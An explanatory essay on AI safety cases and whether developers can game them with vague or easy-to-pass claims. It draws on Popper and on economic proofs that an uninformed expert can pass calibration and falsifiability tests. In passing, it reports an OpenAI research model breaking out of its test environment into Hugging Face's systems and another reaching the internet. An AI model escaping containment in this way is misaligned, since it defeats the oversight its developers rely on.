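# Can AI developers game safety cases by making claims that are hard to falsify?

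## What a safety case claims and what could prove it wrong

A safety case is a step-by-step written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The system's developer writes it, usually before a large decision such as opening a chemical plant or releasing an AI model. A reviewer inside or outside the company then looks for weaknesses, and the decision-makers read both the case and the review. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this process for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It treats a system as unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the case before granting a licence. For AI models, the company's own leadership has so far made the final decision in most cases.

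In a safety case, the developer has to explain why the evidence shows that the system is safe enough, and "safe enough" has to refer to outcomes in the world. Test results or a list of good practices the developer followed do not make a safety case without that explanation. The developer largely chooses how to show that the system is safe enough. Buhl and colleagues count that freedom as an advantage, because nobody can yet specify which safety practices will suit future models. It also lets the developer choose the wording of the claims on which reviewers will judge the model.

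### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Suppose a company wants to offer an AI assistant to the public, and its staff worry that someone will use it to attack a power station. The top claim of their safety case is that the assistant, as released, does not raise the risk of such an attack above an acceptable level. Nobody can test that directly, so the staff break it into smaller claims. One is that an attacker without training would need someone to supply working attack code for industrial control systems, the computers that run turbines and valves. Another is that the assistant, with its filters on, almost never supplies such code. The argument is the reasoning that connects the smaller claims to the top one. The evidence is the observable facts that support the smaller claims, which might include interviews with power-station engineers and the logs of testers who tried to get past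 the filters.

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if correct, would break a step of the safety case. For example, the testers may have asked for the code outright, while a real attacker might collect it in harmless-looking pieces over twenty conversations. Engineers often phrase defeaters with the word "unless". *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose maker claims that it can fly safely in the current wind, which is true unless there is turbulence higher up. For AI, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case with a numbered table of defeaters. One entry is that an AI system may use strategies no human would use, in which case a comparison with human ability would understate the risk. Another is that two of the claims rest on the same indirect method of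 evaluation, so they could fail together.

The paper acknowledges that many of its defeaters would be enough to defeat a case that relied only on the system's lack of ability. They matter less in its own example, which also relies heavily on oversight and other safeguards. Combining safeguards this way is sound engineering, but it makes it harder to say what would prove a case wrong, because the top claim can still hold after several claims beneath it are refuted. Gohar and colleagues cite the computer scientist John Rushby's view that a challenge with no defined scope is itself unfalsifiable. They also warn that poor records of how developers found and resolved defeaters leave room for gaming audits.

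### From reactors to AI models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says the British nuclear industry was the first to formally adopt safety cases, in 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, developers had traditionally shown that a system was safe by showing that its design followed set rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push developers to think through the safety of their own systems as a whole. Safety cases spread as the alternative, and later reached defence, aerospace and self-driving cars.

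Safety cases are widely used, and practitioners mostly consider them effective, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence either way. Feakins and colleagues cite the idea of "paper safety" from the 2009 official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan. On this view, a badly done safety case is a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion.

Interest in safety cases for frontier AI grew rapidly in 2024, when the UK government's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks, the published policies that state which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must give regulators a comparable justification. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases start too late. Safety engineers build a case from a system's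 first design until its retirement, while AI researchers have mostly written about the moment of release.

OpenAI introduced safety cases in the autumn of 2026, starting with training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for a Chinese financial news site, says that another member of staff must write a dissenting report identifying flaws in the case, and that the training team must answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

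OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers models from training through release. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If the grounds for considering a model safe fall short of the standard, OpenAI may halt training or withhold the release. The company had tightened its requirements after a research model broke out of its test environment in July and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

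Under the September guidelines, OpenAI is supposed to activate a plan for pausing all affected training runs when a new problem turns up that could invalidate a safety case. The plan is only useful if someone can tell what would invalidate the case.

### Popper's swans

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a statement is scientific only if it meets a similar requirement. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, because the next one may be black, but a single black swan would disprove the claim. A claim is falsifiable in this sense if we can specify a possible observation that would show it to be wrong. That observation never has to occur, so a true claim can be falsifiable. "Somewhere there is a swan that can sing" is not falsifiable, because however long people search, there may be a singing swan somewhere they haven't looked.

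Popper also saw that defenders can save any claim from refutation by redefining its terms afterwards. Someone who claims that all swans are white can say that a black swan is not really a swan. The terms therefore have to be fixed before the claim is tested. Popper acknowledged a further difficulty with claims about chance, which include many safety claims. No run of heads strictly contradicts the claim that a coin is fair, because a fair coin can produce any run. Testers must therefore agree beforehand how improbable a result has to be for them to treat the claim as refuted.

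### One claim in three wordings

The company with the AI assistant could start by claiming that "the model poses low risk." Suppose that a month later an intruder shuts down a turbine with code from the model. The company can answer that low risk never meant no risk, or that the intruder would have succeeded without the model. No observation clearly contradicts the claim. Real policies contain similar wording. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, allows the release of a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold only once the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". That phrase by itself doesn't specify how small the risks must be.

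A half-specified version might read, "The model will not give untrained users meaningful help in attacking industrial control systems." The company has now specified a type of event and a group of users. The claim would be proved false if a teenager with no training blacked out a city by following the model's instructions step by step. Almost anything short of that is open to argument, because the company has not specified how much help is meaningful, how long the claim holds or who will check.

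The full version of the claim is: "In each of the six months after release, an outside laboratory will make 20,000 attempts, using an agreed list of methods, to get the model to produce code that disables a standard test controller. No more than 1 in 1,000 attempts will succeed." This version specifies the event (a disabled controller), the threshold (1 in 1,000), the period (six months) and the method of measurement (the laboratory's attempts).

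Because the claim is about a probability, the parties still need to agree on what result would refute it. If the model leaked at exactly the permitted rate, the laboratory would expect 20 successes a month, and the count would exceed 30 by chance in a little over 1% of months (treating the attempts as independent). The parties could therefore agree that any month with more than 30 successes refutes the claim. A model that leaked at twice the permitted rate would average 40 successes a month and exceed 30 in about 94% of months.

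Developers sometimes make claims this specific. OpenAI says the system that controls its research jobs stops model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, 日本時事新聞 reports. One job still producing output a minute after the order would refute that claim.

### Four kinds of claim that are easy to confuse

Critics of a safety case may call a claim empty when they mean it is wrong, or untestable when the problem is that the test is too easy. The table uses the same imaginary company to show how four such problems differ.

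| Problem | Example | What observation can do |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is false | "No more than 1 attempt in 1,000 will succeed", and the laboratory counts 55 successes in 20,000 | Refute it |
| The claim is vague | "The model poses low risk" | Nothing clear, whatever happens |
| The claim is precise, but nobody can check it in practice | "The yearly chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below 1 in 10 million" | Refute it in principle, after an impossible wait |
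| The claim is precise, and its author chose it because it is easy to pass | "Nobody will use the model to shut down a national power grid before the end of March" | Refute it, but it will probably pass even if the model is dangerous |

A false claim stated precisely causes the least trouble because the laboratory will catch it. The claim about 1,000 deaths looks more rigorous but is much harder to test. Buhl and colleagues use this threshold to illustrate a possible safety objective. At exactly that rate, such an event would occur once in ten million years on average. A system a thousand times more dangerous would still have a 99.99% chance of getting through its first year without one. Supporting the claim by observation alone, at the customary 95% confidence, would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event, added up over all comparable systems.

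Reviewers of a claim like this have to judge the argument for it instead. Buhl and colleagues suggest that early AI safety cases could rely on substitutes such as capability thresholds, which evaluators can test now. The argument then needs an extra step from the substitute to the harm itself, and that step can have its own defeaters.

The power-grid claim has the opposite defect. It names an event and a date, its threshold is zero, and an investigation of any shutdown could settle the matter. But shutdowns of national grids are rare, so we learn almost nothing from a pass. If a well-guarded model would pass with a probability of 99.9% and a badly guarded one with 99%, a pass raises the odds that the model is well guarded by a factor of only about 1.01. In the laboratory's test, a model that leaks at half the permitted rate will nearly always pass in a given month, while one that leaks at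 twice the permitted rate will pass about 6% of the time, so a pass raises the odds in favor of the safer model by a factor of about 16. Popper, too, gave a theory little credit for surviving a test that it was bound to survive.

A developer can also make a precise claim about the wrong quantity without intending to mislead. The 35-second figure measures the time between an order to stop and the stop. When one of OpenAI's research models reached the internet on 20 September, monitoring caught the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but according to 日本時事新聞 the job kept running for about another two and a half hours. Most of that delay was spent deciding what to do, which a claim about the speed of the switch does not cover.

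### Honest vagueness

Open-ended wording in a safety case is not always a trick. An engineer who writes "low risk" may have no basis for a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a field without a stable scientific consensus, because the technology changes so fast. Buhl and colleagues defend some loose wording. They think highly specific commitments may be inappropriate for more capable future models, which are poorly understood, and that safety cases are well suited to judgements such as "the safeguards are sufficient".

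A vague claim gives the reviewer nothing definite to check, whatever the developer's motive, but the remedy may differ. If the reviewer demands precision, a developer who is hiding the relevant number can comply by disclosing it. A developer who does not know the number has to invent one, admit ignorance and perhaps lose the approval, or look for a precise claim that is almost certain to come true.

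The first question is whether a developer can win approval with vague claims. Buhl and colleagues accept that inadequate cases might sometimes pass, because review depends on judgement. The second is whether it would be enough for reviewers to reject every vague claim. The power-grid claim is a reason to doubt that it would, and economists who study the testing of experts give a stronger one. They have proved that, under some tests, a person who knows nothing about the subject can make precise predictions and still be nearly sure to pass.

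## Proofs that an ignorant expert can pass a test

These proofs come from expert testing theory, the branch of economics that studies whether a test can distinguish an expert who knows something from one who only wants to pass. Its papers usually describe a tester, Alice, who wants to understand some process, such as the daily weather, and Bob, who claims to understand it already. Bob may be an informed expert, who knows the probabilities, or an uninformed expert, who knows nothing about the process and submits a prediction anyway. Alice has no theory of her own to compare with his, so she has to judge him by what happens afterwards.

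### Alice, Bob and the test

*A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) sets out the model in a standard form. Each day has one of two outcomes, 1 or 0, such as rain or no rain. Before any data arrive, Bob gives Alice a theory, $P$, which he can't revise later. A theory states the probability of rain on the next day given any possible record of past days, so it also fixes the probability of every possible sequence of wet and dry days. Bob's theory could be as simple as "the chance of rain is 50% every day, whatever happened before", or it could fill a thousand pages.

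Alice's test specifies which weather sequences she will accept as consistent with each theory $P$ that Bob might announce. These sequences form the acceptance set, $A_P$. If Bob announces the 50% theory, she might accept any sequence with between 469 and 531 wet days in the first 1,000. If the theory is true, the number of wet days will fall in that range about 95% of the time.

Statisticians call the rejection of a true theory a type I error. Alice wants to avoid it, because she would be dismissing the expert she was looking for. Her test controls for type I error if

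$$P(A_P) \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad \text{for every theory } P,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number, such as 5%. In words, whichever theory is true, an expert who announces it will probably pass.

An uninformed Bob has no reason to prefer one theory to another, but he can choose among them by lottery. Let $\zeta$ be the odds he uses. Alice's test is manipulable if there is some lottery for which

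$$\zeta(\{P : s \in A_P\}) \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad \text{for every sequence } s.$$

This means that whatever the weather does, the theory Bob happened to draw will probably pass.

The formulas look alike but differ in what is random. The formula for type I error fixes the theory and treats the weather as random, whereas in the formula for manipulability the weather is fixed, even at its worst for Bob, and only his lottery is random. He knows the lottery's odds exactly because he set them, so he can be confident of passing without having any opinion about rain. Alice sees only the theory he drew and can't tell whether he worked it out or picked it at random. If her test is manipulable and Bob knows what it is, she can predict the verdict before collecting any data.

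### Calibration

This line of research started with a test called calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which he forecast a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days for which he forecast 20%, and so on. People also judge prediction markets and political pundits by their calibration. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a survey of the field, quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock on optimists who gave a probability of 65% to rosy scenarios, only 15% of which came true.

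To measure calibration, Alice can group the days by forecast. For each forecast $d$, let $n(d)$ be the number of days on which Bob used it and $\bar a(d)$ the share of those days that were wet. Over $T$ days, his calibration error is

$$K = \sum_d \frac{n(d)}{T}\,|\bar a(d) - d|,$$

which is the average distance between what he forecast and how often it rained.

Foster and Vohra give an example of how little calibration measures. Suppose that dry and wet days alternate forever. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who says 0% on dry days and 100% on wet days. A third, who says 10% on dry days and 90% on wet days, has a calibration error of 10 percentage points, although his forecasts are more useful for planning than a constant 50%.

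Calibration is therefore a weak standard, but a forecaster who says 50% every day will still fail it in a desert. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) asked whether a forecaster could be sure of meeting it in any climate. They treated forecasting as a game against an imaginary opponent, Nature, who picks the weather. Nature can beat a forecaster who cannot randomise, for example by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so that every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. But a forecaster who can randomise can bring his forecasts and the observed frequencies as close together as he likes, on every possible sequence of weather.

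Many economists found the result absurd. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), several journals rejected the paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true". Foster and Vohra had circulated the paper as a technical report in 1991, seven years before it was published.

### Why random forecasts work

One way to stay calibrated is to track how often it rains after each forecast. Suppose Bob uses only multiples of 10%. So far it has rained on more than 40% of the days when he said 40%, and on less than 50% of the days when he said 50%. (There is always a neighbouring pair like this unless some forecast exactly matches how often it rained, because it can't rain on less than 0% or more than 100% of days.) Today he tosses a fair coin to choose between forecasting 40% and 50%.

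If it rains, a forecast of 40% adds 0.6 of a day to his total error and a forecast of 50% removes 0.5, for an average increase of 0.05. If it stays dry, a forecast of 40% removes 0.4 and a forecast of 50% adds 0.5, so the average increase is again 0.05. His total error therefore grows by about 0.05 a day whatever the weather, which means that in the long run his forecasts are off by about 5 percentage points. A finer scale would reduce that. The result holds even if the weather is chosen with full knowledge of his method and record, as long as the choice can't depend on how today's coin will land. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) is a tutorial on similar algorithms, which derive predictions by correcting past mistakes and need no insight into what will happen next.

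Hart's proof is less concrete, but the same reasoning applies to many tests besides calibration. He imagines a rainmaker who controls the weather and wants the forecaster to fail. Suppose first that the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, including the odds of any dice the rainmaker rolls. The forecaster could then announce the true probability of rain each day, rounded to the nearest 10%. When he said 70%, the true probability would be between 65% and 75%. Over enough days, chance would move the observed frequency by at most another 5 points or so, to between 60% and 80%. So whatever the rainmaker's strategy, the forecaster has a reply with a calibration error of at most 10 points.

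But Bob doesn't know the rainmaker's strategy, so he needs a single way of forecasting that works against all of them. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, shows that one exists. In a game between two players with finitely many options, if one player has a good reply to each strategy of the other, he also has one strategy that does equally well against them all, provided he can randomise. Hart notes that this kind of inference is normally a fallacy. For example, the fact that every child has a mother doesn't imply that one woman is the mother of all children.

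He also calculates that after $N^3$ days, Bob can guarantee an expected calibration error of at most $1/N$. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10 percentage points therefore takes 1,000 days, or less than three years, while 1 percentage point takes a million days. The minimax argument proves that a suitable strategy exists without constructing one, but other proofs do construct one.

### Stricter tests

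Alice may have chosen a bad test. Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* recommends judging expertise by the Brier score instead, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). The score combines calibration error with a measure of how well the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) repeats the warning that calibration alone can't distinguish expertise from an uninformative procedure. When wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always says 50% and a perfect forecaster are both calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.

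Alice doesn't know what a good score would be. If rain is as unpredictable as a coin toss, 0.25 is the best score that even a perfectly informed expert can expect, so he would fail under any stricter pass mark. In their survey, Foster and Vohra make this point about a similar score based on logarithms. Such scores are good for comparing two forecasters, but to use one as a pass-or-fail test, Alice would have to know in advance how predictable the weather is.

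Alternatively, Alice could keep the calibration test but apply it to more groups of days. Suppose the weather repeats the pattern dry, dry, wet, wet. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated over all days, over odd-numbered days and over even-numbered days. But it always rains after two dry days, so Alice would catch him if she separately checked the days that follow two dry days. How many groups does she need to check?

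*Any Inspection is Manipulable* (Lehrer, 2001) showed that if the tester can number her checks one after another, even in an infinite list, some forecasting method passes all of them on every sequence of weather. Bob can therefore pass without knowing anything about the weather. Such a list can include every check that a computer program could perform. If she instead draws a check at random and keeps it secret, Bob can still pass almost every check she might draw, as long as he knows the odds. Lehrer adds that when the list contains everything a computer could check, no computer could run the forecasting method. In that case, Bob can pass only in principle.

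Alvaro Sandroni's *The reproducible properties of correct forecast* (2003) went beyond calibration by letting Alice use any rule that turns a fixed number of daily forecasts and outcomes into a pass or a fail. As Foster and Vohra restate the theorem, if an expert who forecasts the true probabilities passes the test with probability $1-\varepsilon$, an uninformed expert can also pass it with probability $1-\varepsilon$, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

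The simplest case is a test that lasts a single day. Alice wants to reject a true theory no more than 5% of the time. If she failed a forecast of 50% whenever it rained, an expert who knew that the chance of rain was 50% would fail half the time. The same would happen if she failed it whenever it stayed dry. She therefore has to pass a forecast of 50% whatever the weather, so Bob, who knows nothing, can pass by saying 50%.

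Over many days Bob can't rely on one safe forecast, but a minimax argument shows that he can still pass. If he knew the probabilities that governed the weather, he could announce them and pass, because Alice has promised not to reject the truth. He would therefore have a good reply to any probability distribution Nature chose. This holds even if Nature chose at random, because a lottery over distributions is itself a distribution that Bob could announce. By the minimax theorem, he then has a single lottery over forecasts that works well whatever Nature does. Alice's promise, which protects the informed expert, therefore also allows an uninformed one to pass. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, describe the uninformed expert as exploiting two weaknesses of the tester: she doesn't know the process herself, and she has limited data.

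Sandroni's tests had to finish by a fixed date. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, removed that limit and let Alice examine an infinite record of forecasts and outcomes before she decides. His theorem covers all tests in a very broad mathematical class, the Borel tests. He found a test outside the class that Bob can't manipulate, but only by using the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees some objects exist without showing how to build them.

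In all these results, Alice looks only at the forecasts Bob made given the weather that actually occurred. If she can also examine what his theory would have predicted had the weather been different, some tests are no longer manipulable. But even those tests may not help her within a limited time. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) proves that, for any test that rarely rejects the truth, Bob can choose any date, however distant, and draw his theory so that he will almost certainly survive until then. If he plans for 10,000 days and Alice has data for 9,000, even a test that would eventually expose him will almost certainly not have done so yet.

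### An urn with ten colours

So far, Bob could announce a theory that gave every sequence of weather some chance of happening. A theory is falsifiable in Popper's strict sense only if it implies that something is impossible. American courts also use falsifiability as part of their standard for keeping "junk science" out of expert testimony. Olszewski and Sandroni (2011), in *Falsifiability*, asked whether requiring a falsifiable theory would keep out an expert who knows nothing.

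In a version of the model with money, Alice offers Bob a contract that rewards him for giving a falsifiable theory and penalizes him if the data later contradict it. She is looking for a screening contract, which an informed expert would accept and an uninformed one would decline. If she finds one, she can learn whether Bob is informed by seeing whether he signs.

The simplest example, in the 2008 working paper *Falsifiability*, involves one draw from an urn containing balls of up to ten colours. Bob is informed if he has looked inside and uninformed if he has not. To sign the contract, he must name at least one colour as impossible, and Alice pays him 12. She then draws a ball. If it has a colour he called impossible, he pays a penalty of 100, for a net loss of 88.

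Suppose the uninformed Bob always says that red is impossible. If the urn contains only red balls, he is certain to lose 88. If he judges every plan by its worst case, he will refuse to sign with this plan. But he can also pick one of the 10 colours at random, with each equally likely. Whatever colour Alice draws, the probability that he named it is then 1 in 10. His expected payoff is therefore 12 − 100/10 = 2, regardless of what the urn contains.

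| Bob's situation | Chance of the penalty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Informed, and one colour is missing from the urn | 0 | 12 |
| Informed, and all ten colours are equally common | 1 in 10 | 2 |
| Uninformed, always names red, and every ball is red | Certain | −88 |
| Uninformed, names a colour at random, any urn | 1 in 10 | 2 |

If Alice cuts the reward to 8, she deters the uninformed Bob, who now expects −2, but she can also deter an informed one. Suppose Bob has looked into the urn and found all ten colours equally common. He has to call one of them impossible, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of coming up, so he also expects −2. With a reward of $u$, a penalty of $d$ and $n$ colours, an informed expert accepts regardless of what is in the urn only if $u \ge d/n$, which is the same condition under which the uninformed expert can sign without expecting a loss.

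The two conditions match because knowing the exact proportions doesn't help Bob when the urn is evenly mixed, since no colour is a safer choice than another. If Alice wants every informed expert to accept, she has to pay enough to satisfy him even with that urn. An uninformed Bob who picks a colour at random has the same odds with every urn as he would with the evenly mixed one.

The contract also gives honest experts a reason to make false claims. The informed Bob with the evenly mixed urn knows that every colour is possible, but because Alice requires a falsifiable claim, he can collect his reward only by falsely saying that one is impossible.

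Demanding a bolder claim doesn't help. Suppose Bob must name three impossible colours. If the urn is evenly mixed, an informed Bob has a 3 in 10 chance of the penalty, so Alice must raise the reward to at least 30 to keep him. If she pays 32, his expected payoff is 2. An uninformed Bob can get the same chance of the penalty and the same expected payoff by picking three colours at random. Olszewski and Sandroni find that the contract fails in the same way however many colours Bob has to rule out.

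### Endless data and unlimited penalties

One draw from an urn is very little data, and Alice might hope to do better over a long period. In the main theorem, she observes an outcome every day forever. Bob's theory counts as falsifiable only if, after any finite history, it rules out some finite continuation, so he can't make one risky prediction about the first week and be safe afterwards. If the data ever contradict the theory, he incurs the penalty.

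The theorem states that for any reward $u > 0$ and any penalty $d > 0$, there is a lottery over falsifiable theories that gives Bob a positive expected payoff on every possible sequence of outcomes.

Olszewski and Sandroni prove it by constructing the lottery. Suppose Alice pays 1 for the theory and charges 1,000 if the data contradict it. Bob divides the future into blocks of 11 days, 12 days, 13 days and so on. For each block, he tosses coins to choose one exact pattern of wet and dry days. His theory treats every day as a fair coin toss, except that it rules out the chosen pattern in each block. Every future block has a pattern that would refute the theory, so it remains falsifiable forever.

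The first block has 2,048 possible patterns, and whichever one occurs, the chance that Bob ruled it out is 1 in 2,048. The chance is 1 in 4,096 for the second block, and it halves again with each block after that. The chance that Bob ever rules out a pattern that occurs is therefore below 1 in 1,024. His expected penalty is less than 1,000/1,024, or about 0.98, which is smaller than the reward of 1. If Alice raises the penalty to a million, Bob can start with a block of 21 days and still expect to gain.

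Several of the assumptions are deliberately unrealistic. Alice never runs out of data and never stops testing. Bob cares as much about a penalty in a thousand years as about one tomorrow, and Alice can set a penalty of any size without bankrupting him. He knows nothing about the process and judges the contract by the sequence of outcomes that would be worst for him.

These assumptions all make the contract less attractive to Bob, and he still signs it. He would find it easier to accept if Alice could watch for only ten years, if the law capped the penalty, or if he discounted distant losses, had a little knowledge or felt more hopeful. Because the extreme assumptions are the hardest case for the conclusion, it also holds in milder ones. They therefore don't restrict the theorem to a world unlike ours, the way extreme assumptions usually do.

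The proof requires the outcomes to be independent of Bob's draw. Someone who controlled the weather and read his theory first could produce a pattern it rules out.

### Paying for confirmation

Alice could reward Bob when the data support his theory, instead of punishing him when they contradict it. Olszewski and Sandroni call this a verification contract. Bob may have to pay a fee at the start, but once the data begin to arrive, any payment must go from Alice to him.

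The urn example shows why this fails too. Suppose Bob pays a fee of 8 and names the colour he expects, and Alice pays him 100 if she draws it. At least one of the ten colours must have a probability of 1 in 10 or more, so an informed expert who names the most likely colour expects to gain at least 100/10 − 8 = 2. An uninformed expert who names a colour at random also expects to gain 2. A fee above 10 would deter the uninformed expert, but it would also deter an informed expert who has seen that the urn is evenly mixed.

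Olszewski and Sandroni prove the general result for verification contracts that keep total payments bounded and leave little money at stake in the remote future. If an informed expert accepts such a contract whatever the true process is, an uninformed expert accepts it too. The proof again uses the minimax theorem. An expert who knew the process generating the data could announce it and expect a payoff of at least zero. Because this holds for every possible process, the theorem implies that an uninformed expert can pick a theory at random, from a suitable distribution, and expect a payoff of at least zero on every sequence of data.

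They also consider a Bob who could become informed if he wanted to. Suppose Alice pays 1 if the data turn out consistent with his theory, and a true theory has a 95% chance of meeting her standard. If Bob spends 0.01 to study the process and learn the truth, his expected payoff is 0.94. If he remains ignorant and chooses the right lottery, he can get as close to 0.95 as he likes. He does better by not studying, and the same is true for any positive cost. A contract of this kind therefore lets in people who know nothing, and also gives an expert who judges his options by the worst case a reason not to learn the truth.

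Contracts with penalties are more promising. The one based on Popper's criterion fails to screen out the uninformed expert, but Olszewski and Sandroni show that some others succeed. These use a different rule for deciding when the data count against a theory.

### What the theorems prove

Olszewski and Sandroni write in the abstract of their published article that when experts are strategic, falsifiability "has no power" to separate scientific theories from worthless ones. Their theorem concerns one way of choosing experts, not falsifiable claims in general. If Alice rewards anyone who brings a falsifiable theory, and punishes him only when the data contradict it, someone who knows nothing can profit by accepting those terms. So requiring falsifiable theories does not by itself screen out ignorant experts. The theorem doesn't show that experts behave this way, or how many could work out the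 right odds.

It also doesn't show that the theories Bob draws are any good. Olszewski and Sandroni note in their 2009 article that forecasts produced by lottery can remain far from the true probabilities. They share only the features of the truth that the test checks. If Alice plans a harvest around Bob's theory, she may lose the harvest even though he passed.

Falsifiability is also still useful to someone who already has a theory and wants to know whether it is true, as Olszewski and Sandroni accept. Their result is about who produced the theory and why. A forecaster who honestly wants to discover his mistakes should make claims that the data can contradict, and his readers will learn something when the data do.

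A reader can also look at what a theory rules out. Bob's theory about the weather excludes one pattern out of 2,048 in the first eleven days and an even smaller share after that. Anyone who read it would notice that it is a coin toss with a few odd exceptions, and would give him little credit when it survived. Alice's contract pays the same for this theory as for one that says it will never rain on a Tuesday. The theorem relies partly on this equal treatment, although the example with three colours shows that requiring bolder claims isn't enough to stop an ignorant expert from passing.

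The more important condition is that every informed expert must accept the contract, including one whose knowledge doesn't help with the claim Alice has asked for. If she is willing to lose some informed experts, she can cut the reward to 8, and the pessimistic Bob will turn the contract down. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) change a different assumption, and argue that falsifiability can identify worthless theories if the informed expert can acquire more information.

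## Proofs that some tests and contracts work

Under the contract based on Popper's criterion, Bob pays a penalty only if the data are impossible under his theory, and he can choose his lottery so that this almost never happens. Olszewski and Sandroni found that Alice can deter an ignorant Bob if she also penalises him for some data that are possible but very unlikely under his theory. In 1843, long before Popper, the mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot proposed treating very unlikely events as impossible.

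### A contract about swans

Olszewski and Sandroni explain their contract with Popper's swan example. Alice and Bob see one swan a day, either white or black. Alice watches for one kind of record, a run of white swans that starts on the first day and ends with a black one. Any theory must give such a record a low probability if the run is long enough. Bob's theory can give a high probability to the first black swan arriving on day 10 or on day 1,000, but the probabilities for all the days add up to at most 1, so they must be low for very late days.

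When Bob hands over his theory, Alice uses it to calculate $m$, the smallest number for which the theory implies at most a 1% chance that the first black swan will come after $m$ or more white ones. If Bob's theory is that each swan has a 50% chance of being white, $m$ is 7. If his theory puts the chance at 99%, $m$ is 459. Alice pays him 5 for the theory and fines him 100 if the first black swan comes after $m$ or more white ones.

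An informed Bob who announces the true probabilities has at most a 1% chance of paying the fine, so he expects to gain at least 4. An ignorant Bob can again draw a theory at random, but each theory has its own $m$. Whatever odds he uses, some number $M$ is large enough that he draws a theory with $m \le M$ at least 95% of the time. If $M$ white swans appear and then a black one, he pays the fine at least 95% of the time and expects to lose at least 90. Because he judges every plan by its worst case, he rejects the contract.

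In general, Alice picks a small probability $\varepsilon$, sets the fine at 1 and offers a reward $\delta$ between $\varepsilon$ and one half. The informed expert's expected payoff is at least $\delta-\varepsilon$, which is positive. The ignorant expert's expected payoff in the worst case is at most $\delta-(1-\delta)=2\delta-1$, which is negative.

Bob could succeed in the earlier proofs because of the minimax theorem, which doesn't apply here. The contest resembles a game in which two players each write down a whole number and the larger number wins. A player who knew the probabilities the other was using to choose a number could nearly always win by writing a big enough one, but no single way of choosing at random does well against every number the opponent might write. Versions of the minimax theorem for games with infinitely many options require a kind of continuity in the payoffs, which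 this contract lacks.

The contract also removes most of the expert's incentive to lie. In the urn example, an informed expert sometimes had to say that a possible colour was impossible in order to collect his reward. Under this contract, he can report exactly what he knows and lose almost nothing if $\varepsilon$ is tiny. Alice can also pay very little, since the reward only has to exceed $\varepsilon$.

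The contract's weakness, which Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge, is that an ignorant Bob fails only on this one odd pattern. If the first swan is black, Alice can never fine him for any of the theories above. He can also delay the danger by announcing that each swan has a 99.99% chance of being white. Then $m$ is about 46,000, so with one swan a day Alice must wait more than a century before she can fine him. The contract deters him only because he gives full weight to a disaster that may come long after that.

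### A test that no lottery can beat

In their 2009 article, Olszewski and Sandroni built a stronger test, the global category test, which checks for infinitely many awkward patterns instead of one. In their example, which again uses wet and dry days, Alice starts with a list of weather sequences chosen so that every possible finite record matches the start of at least one. She could list all the sequences with only finitely many wet days, because any record up to today can be continued with dry days forever.

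Once Alice has Bob's theory, she picks a date for each sequence on the list. Each date is late enough that the theory gives very little probability to weather that follows the sequence up to that date and departs from it later. She rejects the theory if any such weather occurs. She might allow a probability of 1/128 for the first sequence, 1/256 for the second, and half the previous amount for each one after that, so the total probability of rejection under the theory is at most 1/64, about 1.6%. If Bob announces that every day is a fair coin toss, the date is day 7 for the first sequence, day 8 for the second, and so on.

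In symbols, let $s^i$ be the $i$-th listed sequence and $C(s^i_t)$ the set of all sequences that agree with it up to day $t$. For a strictness level $k$, Alice picks the smallest $t$ for which

$$P\big(C(s^i_t)-\{s^i\}\big)\le \frac{1}{2^{k+i}}.$$

The example above uses $k=6$. Alice repeats the procedure for every $k$. She rejects the theory only if she has marked the actual weather at every level and that weather is not a sequence on the list. At each level $k$, the marked weather has a probability of at most $1/2^k$ under Bob's theory, so if the theory is true, she rejects it with probability zero.

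A lottery fails for the same reason as it did with the swans. For each sequence on her list, Alice has picked a date for every theory Bob might draw, so nearly all of these dates will have passed by some later date. Weather that follows the sequence up to that later date is therefore marked for nearly every theory he could have drawn. Every sequence on the list has a patch of such weather around it, so there is a patch close to every possible record. By combining these patches over all the levels, Olszewski and Sandroni prove that any lottery fails with certainty on every weather sequence outside a "first-category" set.

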